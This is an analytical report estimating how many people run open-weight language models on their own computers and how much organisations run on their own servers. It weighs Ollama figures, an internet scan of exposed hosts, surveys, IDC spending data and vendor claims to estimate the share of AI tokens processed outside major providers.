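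## How many people run open models on their own computers?

Several million people probably run an open-weight model on their own computer each month, but most of those models are too small to count as capable. Likely between 200,000 and 4 million people run a capable one. The range is wide because the available figures count downloads, installations, exposed servers or survey answers, which all differ from the number of users for different reasons.

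### Downloads, installations and active users

Most open-weight models are available from Hugging Face, a website that publishes download counts. The site counts any request for a model's files, whether from a person or a script. Suppose a company tests its software on a fresh virtual machine 50 times a day and downloads the model each time. That adds about 1,500 downloads a month without adding any users. A translator who downloaded the same model once in 2024 and has used it every day since adds nothing to this month's count.

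Downloads of GGUF files are a better guide to personal use than total downloads. GGUF is a file format for models, usually quantized ones, that run in llama.cpp, a free program for ordinary computers. Data centres mostly use other software, so a count of GGUF downloads leaves out much of their automated traffic. Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 GGUF models, many of them the same model stored with different numbers of bits per weight, and the count still includes versions that people try but don't keep. It misses copies that people get elsewhere.

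Ollama, whose free program downloads and runs a model with one command, publishes a figure closer to a count of users. When it announced a funding round in July 2026, it claimed 8.9 million monthly active developers, twice as many as in January, though it didn't define "active". It also claimed almost a million new installations a week (Ollama, 2026).

Far fewer than a million people start using Ollama each week and keep using it. The number of users doubled to 8.9 million in about 26 weeks, a net gain of roughly 170,000 a week. If the program was installed nearly a million times a week throughout, there were five or six installations for each user gained. The extra installations would include those by people who tried the program and stopped, those on second computers, and those by automated systems that reinstall it for every test. Tunguz, whose firm led the funding round, writes that the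 number of developers is growing by nearly a million a week. At that rate, Ollama would have gained about 26 million users since January, roughly three times its total, so he has probably confused installations with users.

Some of the 8.9 million may not run models on their own machines either. Ollama also rents out models in its own cloud, through the same program and commands, for people whose computers aren't powerful enough. The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* lists GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi among the models it hosts. Ollama's customers are therefore less likely to run the strongest open-weight models at home than weaker ones. When they use the cloud versions, Ollama is a serving provider like any other. Ollama doesn't publish separate figures for local and cloud use, so the doubling since January doesn't show how fast local use has grown.

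However, the 8.9 million figure leaves out people who use llama.cpp directly or through LM Studio, a rival desktop app. Some people run llama.cpp without knowing it, because developers can build it into other programs. Ollama also reports that people at 85% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, use its software, but a single user may be enough for a company to count.

### Machines left open to the internet

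By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting lets other machines connect, and unless a firewall blocks them, anyone on the internet can then use the model. SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, spent 293 days, from about March to December 2025, searching for computers exposed this way. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 of them in 130 countries.

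Most of these hosts weren't online for long, and 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts appeared more than 100 times each and made up 76% of the 7.23 million observations, or about 240 observations for each of the 23,000. That would fit a scan that recorded each reachable host about once a day. If so, about 25,000 hosts were exposed on a typical day, one-seventh of the total. SentinelLABS also identified a group of 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87% of the time.

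Even the total of 175,108 hosts may include some computers more than once. Scanners usually tell hosts apart by their internet addresses, and many home connections get a new address from time to time. A home computer that had five addresses over the 293 days could be recorded as five short-lived hosts.

Many of the machines were on cloud platforms rather than in homes. When SentinelLABS classified hosts by type of network operator, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. When it grouped the networks into broader tiers, only 32% were on telecom or residential networks and another 32% were on the largest cloud platforms. It couldn't assign 16% to any tier. Running Ollama in a cloud data centre is self-hosting on rented chips, not local inference. Virginia, which has a dense cluster of cloud data centres, had 18% of the US hosts. A little over 30% of all hosts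 were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The scan couldn't find computers that kept the default setting, and they are probably the great majority. Ollama had about 4.5 million monthly users in January 2026, so 25,000 exposed hosts would be about one for every 180 users. Multiplying the host count in future scans by 180 wouldn't reliably estimate the number of users, because people who open a server to the internet aren't typical. Some do it by mistake, and others run a model for colleagues or for an app. Strangers can also use an exposed host without its owner knowing.

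The scan is more useful as evidence of what people run, because an exposed host lists its installed models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the three most common families, in that order, whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days online. Of the model files whose precision it recorded, 72% were in 4-bit formats. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, found on 26% of hosts, with 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion close behind. The best models for a gaming graphics card at that time had about 30 billion weights.

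Most exposed hosts therefore seem to have run models well below the bar for a capable model. The family names may make the models look older than they were, since "Qwen2" can include later models with the same architecture, such as the 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The models' sizes are stronger evidence of low capability, but cheap rented servers often have no graphics card, so the people who rent them may choose smaller models than people with gaming PCs do. An installed model also isn't necessarily in use. Hosts on home and telecom networks had more models installed on average than other hosts, but were less likely to be running one when SentinelLABS checked.

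### What surveys ask about local models

The most direct survey question comes from the Czech Republic, where the polling agency STEM/MARK surveyed 506 adults chosen to represent the country's internet users in July 2026. Of these, 332 used AI. MAM's *Dvě třetiny uživatelů AI nevědí o možnosti lokálního provozu* (2026) reports that 34% of these AI users knew some AI tools can run on their own computer, and 9% used such tools. Among daily AI users, 18% used them. The 9% is about 30 people, so with sampling error alone the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 12%.

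Those 30 people are about 6% of the internet users in the survey, which is hard to reconcile with Ollama's figures. At that rate, a country with 250 million adults online would have 15 million people running AI locally, well above Ollama's worldwide total. Czechs may be unusually keen on local AI, or many people may use software other than Ollama. But some respondents probably misunderstood the question. Someone who has installed ChatGPT's desktop app could reasonably think that it runs on their computer, and others may have had a built-in model in mind. When only a few per cent of people do something, a small number of mistaken answers can double the result.

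Surveys of software developers avoid some of this confusion, but their results are easy to misread. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, reported that 51% of developers building AI agents had used Ollama in the past year. It asked only people who used or developed agents, and 3,758 of its roughly 49,000 respondents answered. About 1,920 of them, or 4% of all respondents, had used Ollama.

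That 4% is a minimum, because Stack Overflow didn't ask the other respondents about Ollama. If the world has about 50 million developers, 4% would be 2 million people in mid-2025, and Ollama's 8.9 million a year later would be 18%. Rapid growth and the respondents who weren't asked about Ollama could explain the difference. The respondents also may not represent developers in general. Our World in Data notes that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

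More recent surveys have clearer results about companies' models. In Stack Overflow (2026), which received 30,903 responses, 75% of language model users used Anthropic's models and 74% used OpenAI's, according to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026). In a survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, the most popular AI tools were Anthropic's Claude Code (39%) and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot (21%), according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). These percentages suggest that local models mostly supplement hosted ones. But they don't put an upper limit on how many developers also run a local model, because many use several tools.

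Developers who use open models usually use closed ones too. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* found that nearly half of more than 1,000 engineers used open-weight models, almost all of them alongside closed ones. In a May 2026 survey by SlashData and Mozilla, 79% of developers who were adding AI to their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones. Both results can include open models hosted by a company, so neither measures how many developers run models on their own computers.

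Small changes in a survey question's wording can make a large difference to estimates of how many people self-host models. In a survey by DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, 59% of respondents said they didn't self-host open models, which implies about 41% did. When the same survey asked which managed or cloud services people used, only 18% mentioned self-hosting. Some people may have skipped that option because self-hosting isn't a managed service. Much of the self-hosting was probably on company servers rather than people's own computers.

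### What workplace data can detect

Data from employers' networks doesn't depend on what people remember or understand. *Ollama Ahead of Azure?* (Press, 2026) introduced a leaderboard from Scarf, which tracks downloads of open-source software. It ranks AI platforms by how many organisations download software packages connected with each one, so a company whose test system downloads a model 1,500 times a month counts only once.

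But a firm where one engineer tried Ollama for an afternoon counts as much as a firm where a thousand people use it every day. A package that connects to Ollama may also send its requests to a server elsewhere in the company or to Ollama's cloud. Security firms that monitor office networks can detect an employee downloading a 20 GB model, but prompts to that model stay on the laptop and create no network traffic. Workplace data can therefore show that local models have reached many organisations, but not how much people use them.

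### How many people own a suitable machine?

A model near the twelve-month cutoff takes up 17 to 19 GB, plus memory for context. It fits comfortably on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, or on a Mac with 32 GB shared between the processor and graphics chip.

Public figures don't show how many people own such machines. The PC games store Steam surveys its customers' hardware every month, but it publishes percentages instead of totals and includes only players who agree to take part. In 2018, Apple stopped reporting how many Macs it sells, and its older figures didn't separate them by memory. Nvidia reports its revenue but not how many DGX Sparks it has sold.

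As a rough estimate, suppose there are 150 million gaming PCs and 3% have a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, which makes 4.5 million. Suppose also that Apple sold 100 million Macs in the past five years and one in ten has at least 32 GB, which adds 10 million. The total is about 15 million machines, though it could easily be half or twice that. Most of their owners bought them for games, video editing or other work and have probably never run a language model.

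Some people can run open models on less specialised hardware. A mixture-of-experts model that has 35 billion weights but uses only 3 billion per token reads about 1.5 GB per token at 4 bits per weight. An ordinary desktop whose main memory delivers 80 GB a second could therefore write up to about 50 tokens a second without a graphics card, though it would process long prompts slowly. Any PC with 32 GB of ordinary memory could hold the model, and there are probably tens of millions of those PCs. Hardware limits therefore make it implausible that 200 million people run capable models locally, but they don't rule out 10 million.

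Far fewer people have the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. Holding all of Kimi K2.6 in memory takes a computer like the $22,299 Mac Studio, which few people would buy for personal use.

### Local agents with remote models

The open-source agent OpenClaw can run on a home computer while its model runs at a provider, so its popularity does not necessarily mean that many people run models locally. The provider may then receive more data than it would from a chat, because agents often include the contents of files in their prompts.

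| Agent, running on a laptop | Model | Outside company that receives the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Claude, through Anthropic's API | Anthropic |
| OpenClaw | Kimi, in Ollama's cloud | Ollama |
| OpenClaw | Qwen, on the same laptop | None |
| Claude Code | Claude, through Anthropic's API | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | Qwen, on the same laptop through Ollama | None |

Surveys often don't distinguish running an agent locally from running a model locally. JetBrains (2026) found that 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents, described as "local agents or remote cloud agents", at least weekly between May and July. "Local" here seems to describe where the agent runs, so it would include the usual version of Claude Code, which runs on a programmer's laptop but calls Anthropic's models. Taking it to mean local inference would greatly overstate how many developers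 run models on their own computers. A reader could also undercount them. Tunguz lists Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the agents that people run with models from Ollama, so a developer who reports using Claude Code may be sending nothing to Anthropic.

SentinelLABS's scan offers weak evidence about agents. About 48% of the exposed hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to ask other software to perform an action. SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that people have set up these systems to act. But the label describes what a host supports, so the 48% could include hosts that people use only for chat.

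Most agents probably still use remote models, since small models do especially badly at agent tasks. Ollama's chief executive, Jeff Morgan, believes that open models became good enough for agent work such as coding around January 2026, according to The Next Web. But the open models that do this work best are mostly too large for a laptop. Some enthusiasts rely heavily on local models. Tunguz uses them for 70–80% of his work, but he is an investor in Ollama and not a typical user.

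### How many run a capable model?

Ollama's 8.9 million monthly users are the best starting point, because the figure is recent, worldwide and closer to a count of people than downloads are. Three adjustments turn it into a rough estimate for mid-2026:

- **Local use:** Perhaps 50% to 90% of the 8.9 million are real people who run at least some models on their own machines. The rest use only Ollama's cloud, or are duplicates and automated systems.
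- **Other software:** People who use LM Studio, llama.cpp or similar programs but not Ollama might add anything from almost nobody to as many users again.
- **Capable models:** Perhaps 5% to 25% of local users run a model near the twelve-month cutoff. The scan suggests that such users were a minority in 2025, but small models have improved a lot since then.

The lowest values give about 220,000 people (8.9 million × 0.5 × 0.05), and the highest give 4 million (8.9 million × 2 × 0.9 × 0.25). A reasonable central guess is about a million.

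The adjustments are judgements, and the share running capable models affects the estimate most. The main evidence for that share is the scan, which mostly predates the models people would now choose, such as Gemma 4 31B. Surveying a random sample of people about which model they run and on what machine would narrow the range considerably.

The answer also depends heavily on which models count.

| What the person runs locally | Likely monthly users, mid-2026 |
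|---|---|
| Any open-weight model | 4 to 16 million |
| A model near the twelve-month cutoff | 0.2 to 4 million |
| One of the largest open-weight models, clearly within the cutoff | Probably fewer than 100,000 |

The last row is the least certain because it is based only on the price of the machines. A nine-month cutoff would exclude nearly everyone in the middle row.

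## How much AI do organisations run on their own servers?

Organisations in North America and Europe probably run less than a tenth of their language-model work on servers they own. They spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI hardware, but they use part of it to train models or for other kinds of machine learning. Other estimates of the share are much higher, but they come mostly from companies that sell on-premises equipment or the software to manage it.

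### Three ways to keep prompts in-house

An organisation that doesn't want a serving provider to read its prompts can run an open-weight model on its own servers or on rented chips. It can also pay a developer to install a closed model in its data centre.

An organisation with its own servers can run much larger models than most people can at home. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of fast memory, enough to hold Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits per weight and leave room for many users' conversations. On-premises use is therefore more likely than home use to involve a capable model. Smaller sites have options too. Fierce Network's *AT&T's AI advice* (2026) reports that AMD designed a new card, the Instinct MI350P, to run models with up to 260 billion weights in existing company data centres without facility upgrades.

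Organisations can rent chips instead of buying them, but this involves a compute provider, which may also give them a lot of help running models. Microsoft, for example, describes its Foundry Managed Compute service as a way to get dedicated graphics chips without managing the infrastructure. The more of the software a cloud company manages, the harder it is to tell renting chips from using a hosted model.

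Closed models can also run on a customer's premises. According to Futurum's *Is the Cloud Too Expensive for Agentic AI?*, Google's Gemini 3 can run on one of Dell's servers in a confidential computing environment, which encrypts data in memory while the chip works on it. This makes it hard for the customer to copy the weights. The French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere also sell private installations.

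Futurum lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex among Dell's on-premises partnerships, but a partnership doesn't necessarily mean the model's weights are on the customer's own servers. Codex, for example, is an agent that can work with a remote model.

The network connection mainly determines how much the developer of an installed model can see. Google offers a connected version of its on-premises system and an "air-gapped" version with no link to Google or the internet. Google can't see prompts sent to the air-gapped version and will learn of misuse only if the customer reports it. A connected system can send back billing counts and error reports, and the contract determines whether the developer gets anything more. In both cases the developer can withhold updates or decline to renew the licence, but it can't identify and ban an individual employee who misuses the model.

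### What spending on AI servers shows

IDC estimates global spending on servers and storage for AI, and how much of this hardware goes into "cloud and shared" facilities. The rest is the closest public proxy for on-premises hardware.

| Period | Total spending | Share in cloud and shared facilities | Remainder per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $47.4 billion | 72% (servers only) | about $6 billion |
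| Second quarter of 2025 | $82.0 billion | 84.1% | $13.0 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $86 billion | over 86% | under $12 billion |

The 2024 figures come from IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Surpass the $200Bn USD Mark* (2025). The others come from IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025) and Fernandez's *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* (2026). The figures suggest that organisations' spending on AI hardware outside the cloud roughly doubled, but its share of the total fell by half because cloud companies increased their purchases much faster.

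The size of the shift is uncertain. IDC first put the cloud share for early 2024 at 65% and later raised it to 72%, so changes in its method may account for some of the rise since then. The 86% may also include some private clouds on companies' own premises. IDC's *Cloud Infrastructure Spending continued in accelerated mode in the Fourth Quarter* (2025), part of a separate series, counts dedicated as well as shared environments as cloud, and the AI figures may follow a similar rule.

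Sorting the spending by buyer avoids that problem. In the second quarter of 2025, cloud companies and other digital service providers accounted for 86.7% of the spending. Everyone else, including governments and universities, spent the other 13.3%, or $10.9 billion. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) puts the total for all of 2025 at $318 billion. If that 13.3% share held all year, everyone else would have spent about $42 billion.

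Much of that money didn't pay for language models to answer questions. IDC counts servers for training, for running any kind of AI model, and for traditional business software with some AI functions, and it doesn't publish a separate figure for on-premises inference. Gartner (2026), another research firm, forecasts that spending on rented AI infrastructure in 2026 will be $23.3 billion for inference and $19 billion for training. If organisations divided spending on their own servers in the same way, a little over half of the $42 billion would have gone on inference, and some of that would be for tasks such as detecting fraud.

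Server makers' sales are even harder to interpret, because some of the buyers are cloud companies. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*, report that Dell, the largest brand, sold $22.2 billion of servers that quarter, 165% more than a year earlier. Constellation Research's *Dell Technologies courts on-premises AI workloads from workstation to data center* quotes a Dell executive as saying that Dell's AI Factory range had more than 5,000 customers. He said many were very large cloud companies or states, but he also described a growing base of ordinary businesses.

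The memory shortage has raised server prices, so higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean more machines sold. Stolarski and colleagues found that revenue from servers with graphics chips rose 28% in a year, while the number sold fell by almost 11%. The average price rose from about $118,600 to $170,200.

The customers Dell names also use on-premises AI in varied ways. The drug maker Eli Lilly runs a system of more than 1,000 graphics chips for drug discovery and manufacturing. Samsung uses Dell's equipment to monitor its factories and catch faults. Both companies keep a lot of AI in-house, but these uses have little to do with the chatbots and agents that providers serve and oversee.

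### Where companies say they run inference

Akamai's *The State of AI Inference 2026* (2026) surveyed 200 people who influence how their organisations run AI. Akamai, which sells distributed computing that runs AI close to its users, designed the survey with the research agency Adience. The respondents worked in Europe, the United States and Canada, and two-thirds were engineers.

In a March 2026 survey, 46% of respondents said they ran inference in a single cloud region and 22% in several. Another 19% used a mix of cloud, on-premises servers and the "edge", meaning machines close to where people use or collect the data, such as in a shop or factory. That leaves 13% unaccounted for, so if each respondent gave one answer, at most 32% ran any inference on their own premises.

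The share of inference run on-premises is probably much lower than the share of organisations that run some there. Suppose every organisation does the same amount of inference, and those with a mix run 30% of it on their own machines. On-premises inference would then be about 6% of the total if the unexplained 13% of organisations ran none there, and about 19% if they ran all of it there. The claim that "a third of companies run AI on-premises" could therefore be correct and still give a very misleading impression of the volume.

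Only about a quarter of the respondents worked for organisations with 500 or more employees, and larger organisations may run more of their AI on-premises. The survey also covered AI other than language models. The most common use was personalised recommendations, at 56%, and 40% of respondents used AI to assess fraud, risk or transactions.

Akamai would benefit from evidence that companies are leaving central clouds, but respondents to its survey expected almost no change. For the next one to two years, 45% planned to use a single cloud region and 19% a mix. Akamai still writes that "the destination for the next era of AI is clear: the edge". It bases this on the 60% of respondents who called closeness to users important or critical, but that opinion doesn't show that they plan to move.

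Results also depend on how the question is worded. In the DataTalks.Club survey, two questions about self-hosting produced conflicting answers, and neither separated owned servers from rented ones.

Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* reports a Gartner estimate that sets a tighter limit: open models support less than 10% of businesses' AI use cases today and will support more than half within two years. Companies run many of those models in the cloud, so the share on their own servers must be smaller. Closed models installed on customers' premises would probably add little. This estimate is the main reason to think the on-premises share is below a tenth, though counting use cases gives a small tool the same weight as one that handles every customer call.

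### The forecast that 60% of AI will be on-premises

Tenry Fu, the chief executive of Spectro Cloud, made a more dramatic forecast in an interview by Asplund, *Tenry Fu, CEO of Spectro Cloud*. He predicted that most large companies will eventually run 60% of their AI on-premises and 30% in the cloud, and send the remaining 10% to frontier models through APIs. He gave no date and cited no data. Spectro Cloud sells software for running models locally, which it claims can reduce the cost of tokens by up to 70%.

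Others stated the prediction more firmly when they repeated it. In Asplund's summary of the interview, large companies are already "trending toward" the 60/30/10 split. Sacra, the research company that published the interview, then repeated this wording in a separate article, *60% On-Prem Enterprise AI*. A reader who saw only that title could easily mistake the figure for a measurement.

Fu didn't specify whether he meant 60% of tokens, spending or computation, and his idea of on-premises AI is broad. He expects half of the 60% to run at the edge, and his main example is a shop that uses video to recognise customers' faces and offer them promotions. A few cameras running all day could account for a lot of inference without anyone sending a prompt to a language model.

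His reasons are also weaker than they sound. He puts open-weight models at most one to two months behind the leading ones, whereas Epoch AI's estimates for early 2026 were four to six months. He describes local tokens as almost free once a company has paid for the hardware, but the hardware is most of the cost. Spectro Cloud's own monthly token bill grew tenfold between January and June, so the company was rapidly increasing its use of paid services before it looked for alternatives. A large move on-premises may still happen, but Akamai's respondents weren't planning one within two years.

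### The claim that on-premises AI saves 87%

At its annual conference in May 2026, Dell claimed that organisations could spend up to 87% less over two years by running agents on its desk-side machines instead of paying for cloud APIs. The figure comes from *The Economics of Agentic AI* (Lewis and Shrout, 2026), a paper from the analyst firm Signal65. Dell commissioned the paper, as a footnote in Hartman's *AI on Your Terms* discloses, and supplied the prices and performance data for its own products. The analysis allowed for energy, management, support and likely cloud discounts, but 87% was the largest saving among the cases Signal65 examined.

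A company may be able to save just as much without buying hardware. At May 2026 prices, switching from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Moonshot's hosted Kimi K2.6 would also have cut the cost of output tokens by 87%. Dell's figure is for customers who run open-weight models, so if it compares them with a leading closed model, much of the saving comes from using a cheaper model. A later report, Signal65's *The Economics of Agentic AI*, makes separate comparisons with hosted open-weight models and frontier models, and its claimed savings rise to as much as 98% against frontier APIs.

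The savings also depend on how much the system is used. In another calculation, Dell's *AI ROI Can Be Huge On Premises* assumes 10,000 users who each send 50 queries of 3,000 tokens every day for four years. That comes to 1.5 billion tokens a day. A company that bought the same system for a tenth of that demand would save much less.

TechInsights' *Dell Technology World 2026* (2026) left out "up to" and reported that businesses "may reduce costs by 87%". It then suggested that the belief that most AI will be in the cloud "may no longer hold". But a possible saving doesn't show where companies run their models.

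Dell drew a similarly unsupported conclusion when it said that over half of agents' workflows run on open-weight models. Its footnote cites rankings from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hosted models. The rankings count tokens rather than workflows. They are evidence that OpenRouter's customers like open-weight models, but not that anyone runs agents on-premises.

### Does AT&T run its open models itself?

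AT&T, the US telecom company, is a good case for testing how far open models and on-premises use overlap. Its chief data and AI officer, Andy Markus, told Dow Jones in August 2026 that open models handled about a quarter of the company's AI use, and that he expected this share to reach 70% to 80%. AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day. It uses only open models to summarise and analyse customer service calls, and also uses them to help manage its network.

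Even the quarter is uncertain. Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy* reports that Mark Austin, a vice-president in AT&T's data office, expected open models to handle 25% to 40% of tokens in 2026. He also said that about 25% of tokens came from uses that still relied on closed models more than a year old, which AT&T planned to replace with open ones. If open models already handled a quarter of tokens, moving those uses would bring the total to about half, more than Austin expected for the year. The two men may have been using different measures, or the quarter attributed to open models may have included planned use.

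There is little evidence that AT&T runs most of these models on its own servers. Markus listed this option as an advantage of open models, but he described a mix of models in the cloud and on AT&T's own hardware as something for the future. AT&T's router, the software that chooses a model for each task, compares prices across several cloud environments, and the company rents chips for some of its largest jobs. AMD (2026) reports that AT&T put a trillion tokens, about three weeks of its usual use, through Microsoft's managed service to select training data for its telecom model, OTel 2.0.

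Other articles link AT&T's 25% figure to self-hosting anyway. In a piece about bringing AI computing in-house, IT Brew gives the figure immediately after a sentence about the benefits of running open models on one's own hardware, so readers could easily conclude that AT&T does a quarter of its AI work on its own machines.

If AT&T did bring all of this work in-house, the hardware would barely register in IDC's totals. A quarter of 45 billion tokens a day is about 11 billion. By Epoch AI's estimate, a fully loaded rack of 72 Nvidia chips could generate almost 35 billion tokens a day with Kimi K2.6, so AT&T's open models might need only part of one rack. Busy periods and spare machines would add to that, but even several racks would cost a tiny fraction of the roughly $90 billion the world spends on AI hardware every three months. A company can therefore move a lot of language-model use on-premises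 without visibly changing the spending figures.

### DeepSeek servers in China

Chinese organisations may do more of their AI work on-premises than Western ones. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Huawei, Lenovo and other manufacturers began selling servers with DeepSeek's models already installed. The buyers, which included local governments, state-owned companies and hospitals, wanted to use the models without sending data to an outside service.

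Sellers' claims and brokers' forecasts are a poor guide to how many of these machines reached customers, but IDC's spending figures put an upper limit on the size of the market. China spent about $9.5 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, 11.6% of the global total, and $7.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These figures cover all AI servers and storage in China, including those of its internet companies. If a tenth of the $7.8 billion went on DeepSeek servers at $150,000 each, manufacturers would have sold about 5,200 that quarter. Both the share and the price are assumptions chosen for illustration.

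The decline counts against the idea that DeepSeek servers set off a boom large enough to change the national total. But it doesn't prove that demand for these servers was weak. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026) attributes a fall in Chinese spending at the end of 2025 to US export restrictions.

A DeepSeek server doesn't necessarily run DeepSeek's best model. At 4 bits per weight, the full R1 takes about 336 GB, while the 32-billion-weight version that DeepSeek distilled from it needs only 16 GB and can run on much cheaper hardware. R1 is now far outside the twelve-month cutoff, so a server counts as running a capable model only if its owner has installed something newer. Sales also don't show whether staff use a machine every day or tried it once after it arrived, and only the owners have the logs needed to check.

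### Why organisations bring AI in-house, and why most don't

Sellers stress cost more than any other motive, and saving money is a good reason for an organisation with heavy, steady use to run its own AI. Few offices use AI that much. If staff use an AI tool for 40 hours a week, a server that does nothing else is idle for the other 128. Parker Johnston, the engineer with the HP desk-side machine, told IT Brew that he fills the idle hours by running agents from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. on jobs such as looking for software vulnerabilities.

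Sudden peaks are harder to handle. Constellation Research reports that one of Dell's developers used a billion tokens in a day, at a cost of $3,400. That is an average of about 11,600 tokens a second. Matching that rate would take nearly six machines running at the speed Johnston got from his, and they might sit idle the next day, whereas a cloud customer pays for the extra capacity only when using it.

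Confidentiality can justify buying a server even when the server saves no money. Johnston gives the example of a bank that processes a loan application on its own machine and deletes the files immediately, so it doesn't have to worry about who can read them or how the cloud is configured. AI companies say they don't train on business customers' data, but Dow Jones reports that some of those customers aren't reassured. Laws can also lead organisations to run AI on their own servers by requiring certain data to stay in the country or under the organisation's control. A cloud company's local data centre may satisfy the first requirement, however.

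Some work has to happen where the data is. Fu points out that sending video from thousands of shops to a data centre is slow and expensive, and that ships, tanks and submarines need to process data on board.

Organisations also want to avoid depending on one supplier, and governments may want to avoid depending on another country. AT&T's chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, told an AMD conference that his company doesn't want to be tied to a particular chip, model or set of tools. A business can avoid such dependence without owning servers, because it can move an open-weight model from one host to another. A model's origin can matter as much as where it runs. According to The Star's *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (2026), AT&T has looked at Chinese models but isn't using them, and works with US models such as Google's Gemma instead.

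Staffing is a serious obstacle. Downloading and starting a model is fairly easy, but Fu says keeping the model and the software around it secure and up to date is not. His company sells a solution, so he has an interest in saying this, but Akamai's respondents gave similar answers. When asked for the biggest barrier to running inference in more places, 19% chose immature tools and platforms, 16% uncertain costs and 14% security.

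The other obstacle is the limited ability of open models. The Star reports that they often do very well at simple, specialised tasks, but that closed models remain best for heavy work such as coding. Fu still prefers frontier models for planning software, but would use local ones to write much of the code. Neil Ward-Dutton, an analyst at IDC, told IT Brew that he expects businesses to run models in many places, including laptops, private clouds and on-premises data centres, but doesn't expect every employee to have an expensive AI workstation.

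## What share of all AI use is outside the major providers, and is it growing?

Models that run where no outside company sees the prompts probably produce between 0.5% and 7% of all AI output, measured in tokens. A central guess is about 2%, and most of that probably comes from organisations' own servers rather than people's computers. This use is growing fast, but providers' traffic has probably grown faster, so the share may well be shrinking. Published token counts are a fairly good basis for estimating providers' traffic, but the evidence on privately run models is much weaker.

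### How many tokens do providers process?

In May 2026, Epoch AI cited an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that providers worldwide processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Google accounted for 1.2 billion a second, much of it probably for the summaries in its search results.

Exponential View soon published a much higher total for mid-2026 of more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month, according to The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*. That is about 11.4 billion tokens a second, and 14 times as many as a year earlier.

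Chinese figures make the higher total more plausible. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) reports an estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, that China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June. That rate, about 5.8 billion tokens a second, would exceed the world total that Epoch AI cited a month earlier.

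But the Chinese figures are hard to reconcile. Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) reports an official count for March that was less than a third as high. CAICT also found that use in June was nearly four times the level of December, which implies about 130 trillion tokens a day in December. Use would then have barely risen between December and March, and more than tripled between March and June. The two bodies may count different things. Some of the jump is probably real, because ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, claims that its Doubao models alone handled 180 trillion tokens a day in June, more than the March count for the whole country, according to iFeng's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026).

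China Telecom's research institute expects a lower total of 100 quadrillion tokens for all of 2026, according to The Standard's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026* (2026). At 500 trillion a day, China would use 92 quadrillion from July to December alone. That would leave only 44 trillion a day for the first half of the year, far below the official count for March. The world total could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two, but 11.4 billion tokens a second is a reasonable starting point for mid-2026.

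These totals mostly leave out private use. Thompson (2026) keeps a running tally of AI output by company. He includes self-hosted open models where he can, but warns that output from models on phones and other devices is largely uncounted.

### Tokens read and tokens written

Providers usually report the tokens their models read and write as one total. Counting only the tokens written allows a better comparison with local machines, because that number can be estimated from a machine's generation speed. It also keeps agents from inflating the total, since they may resend the same long context to a model at every step.

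The ratio of tokens read to tokens written varies a lot with the type of use. Epoch AI's main assumption is eight tokens read for each one written, which is close to the average for requests on OpenRouter, the marketplace for hosted models. It uses 25 to one for coding agents. Thompson uses three to one, which he considers typical of chat.

| Tokens read per token written | Output if providers process 5 billion tokens a second | Output if they process 11.4 billion |
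|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,250 million a second | 2,850 million a second |
| 8 | 560 million a second | 1,270 million a second |
| 25 | 190 million a second | 440 million a second |

### How much do personal computers write?

A simple formula gives the average output of local models:

machines × hours of generation a day ÷ 24 × tokens a second

If ten million local machines each generated text for one hour a day at 40 tokens a second, they would average about 17 million tokens a second over the whole day. If providers generate 560 million tokens a second, the local share would be about 3%. The number of local machines, their hours of use and their speed are all assumptions, and the evidence suggests that at least one of them is too high.

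**Machines.** Between 4 and 16 million people probably run an open-weight model on their own computer each month. If each uses one machine, a reasonable middle estimate is 8 million machines, slightly below the 10 million in the illustration.

**Hours.** At 40 tokens a second, a model generates 144,000 tokens in an hour, or more than 100,000 words. Epoch AI reports that the average answer on OpenRouter is about 800 tokens, so an hour is enough for about 180 answers. Answering 20 questions would take a local chatbot less than seven minutes, and many monthly users won't open the program every day. A few people run agents all night, which raises the average. Fifteen minutes a day is a plausible guess for the average across monthly users, but the true figure could be four minutes or an hour.

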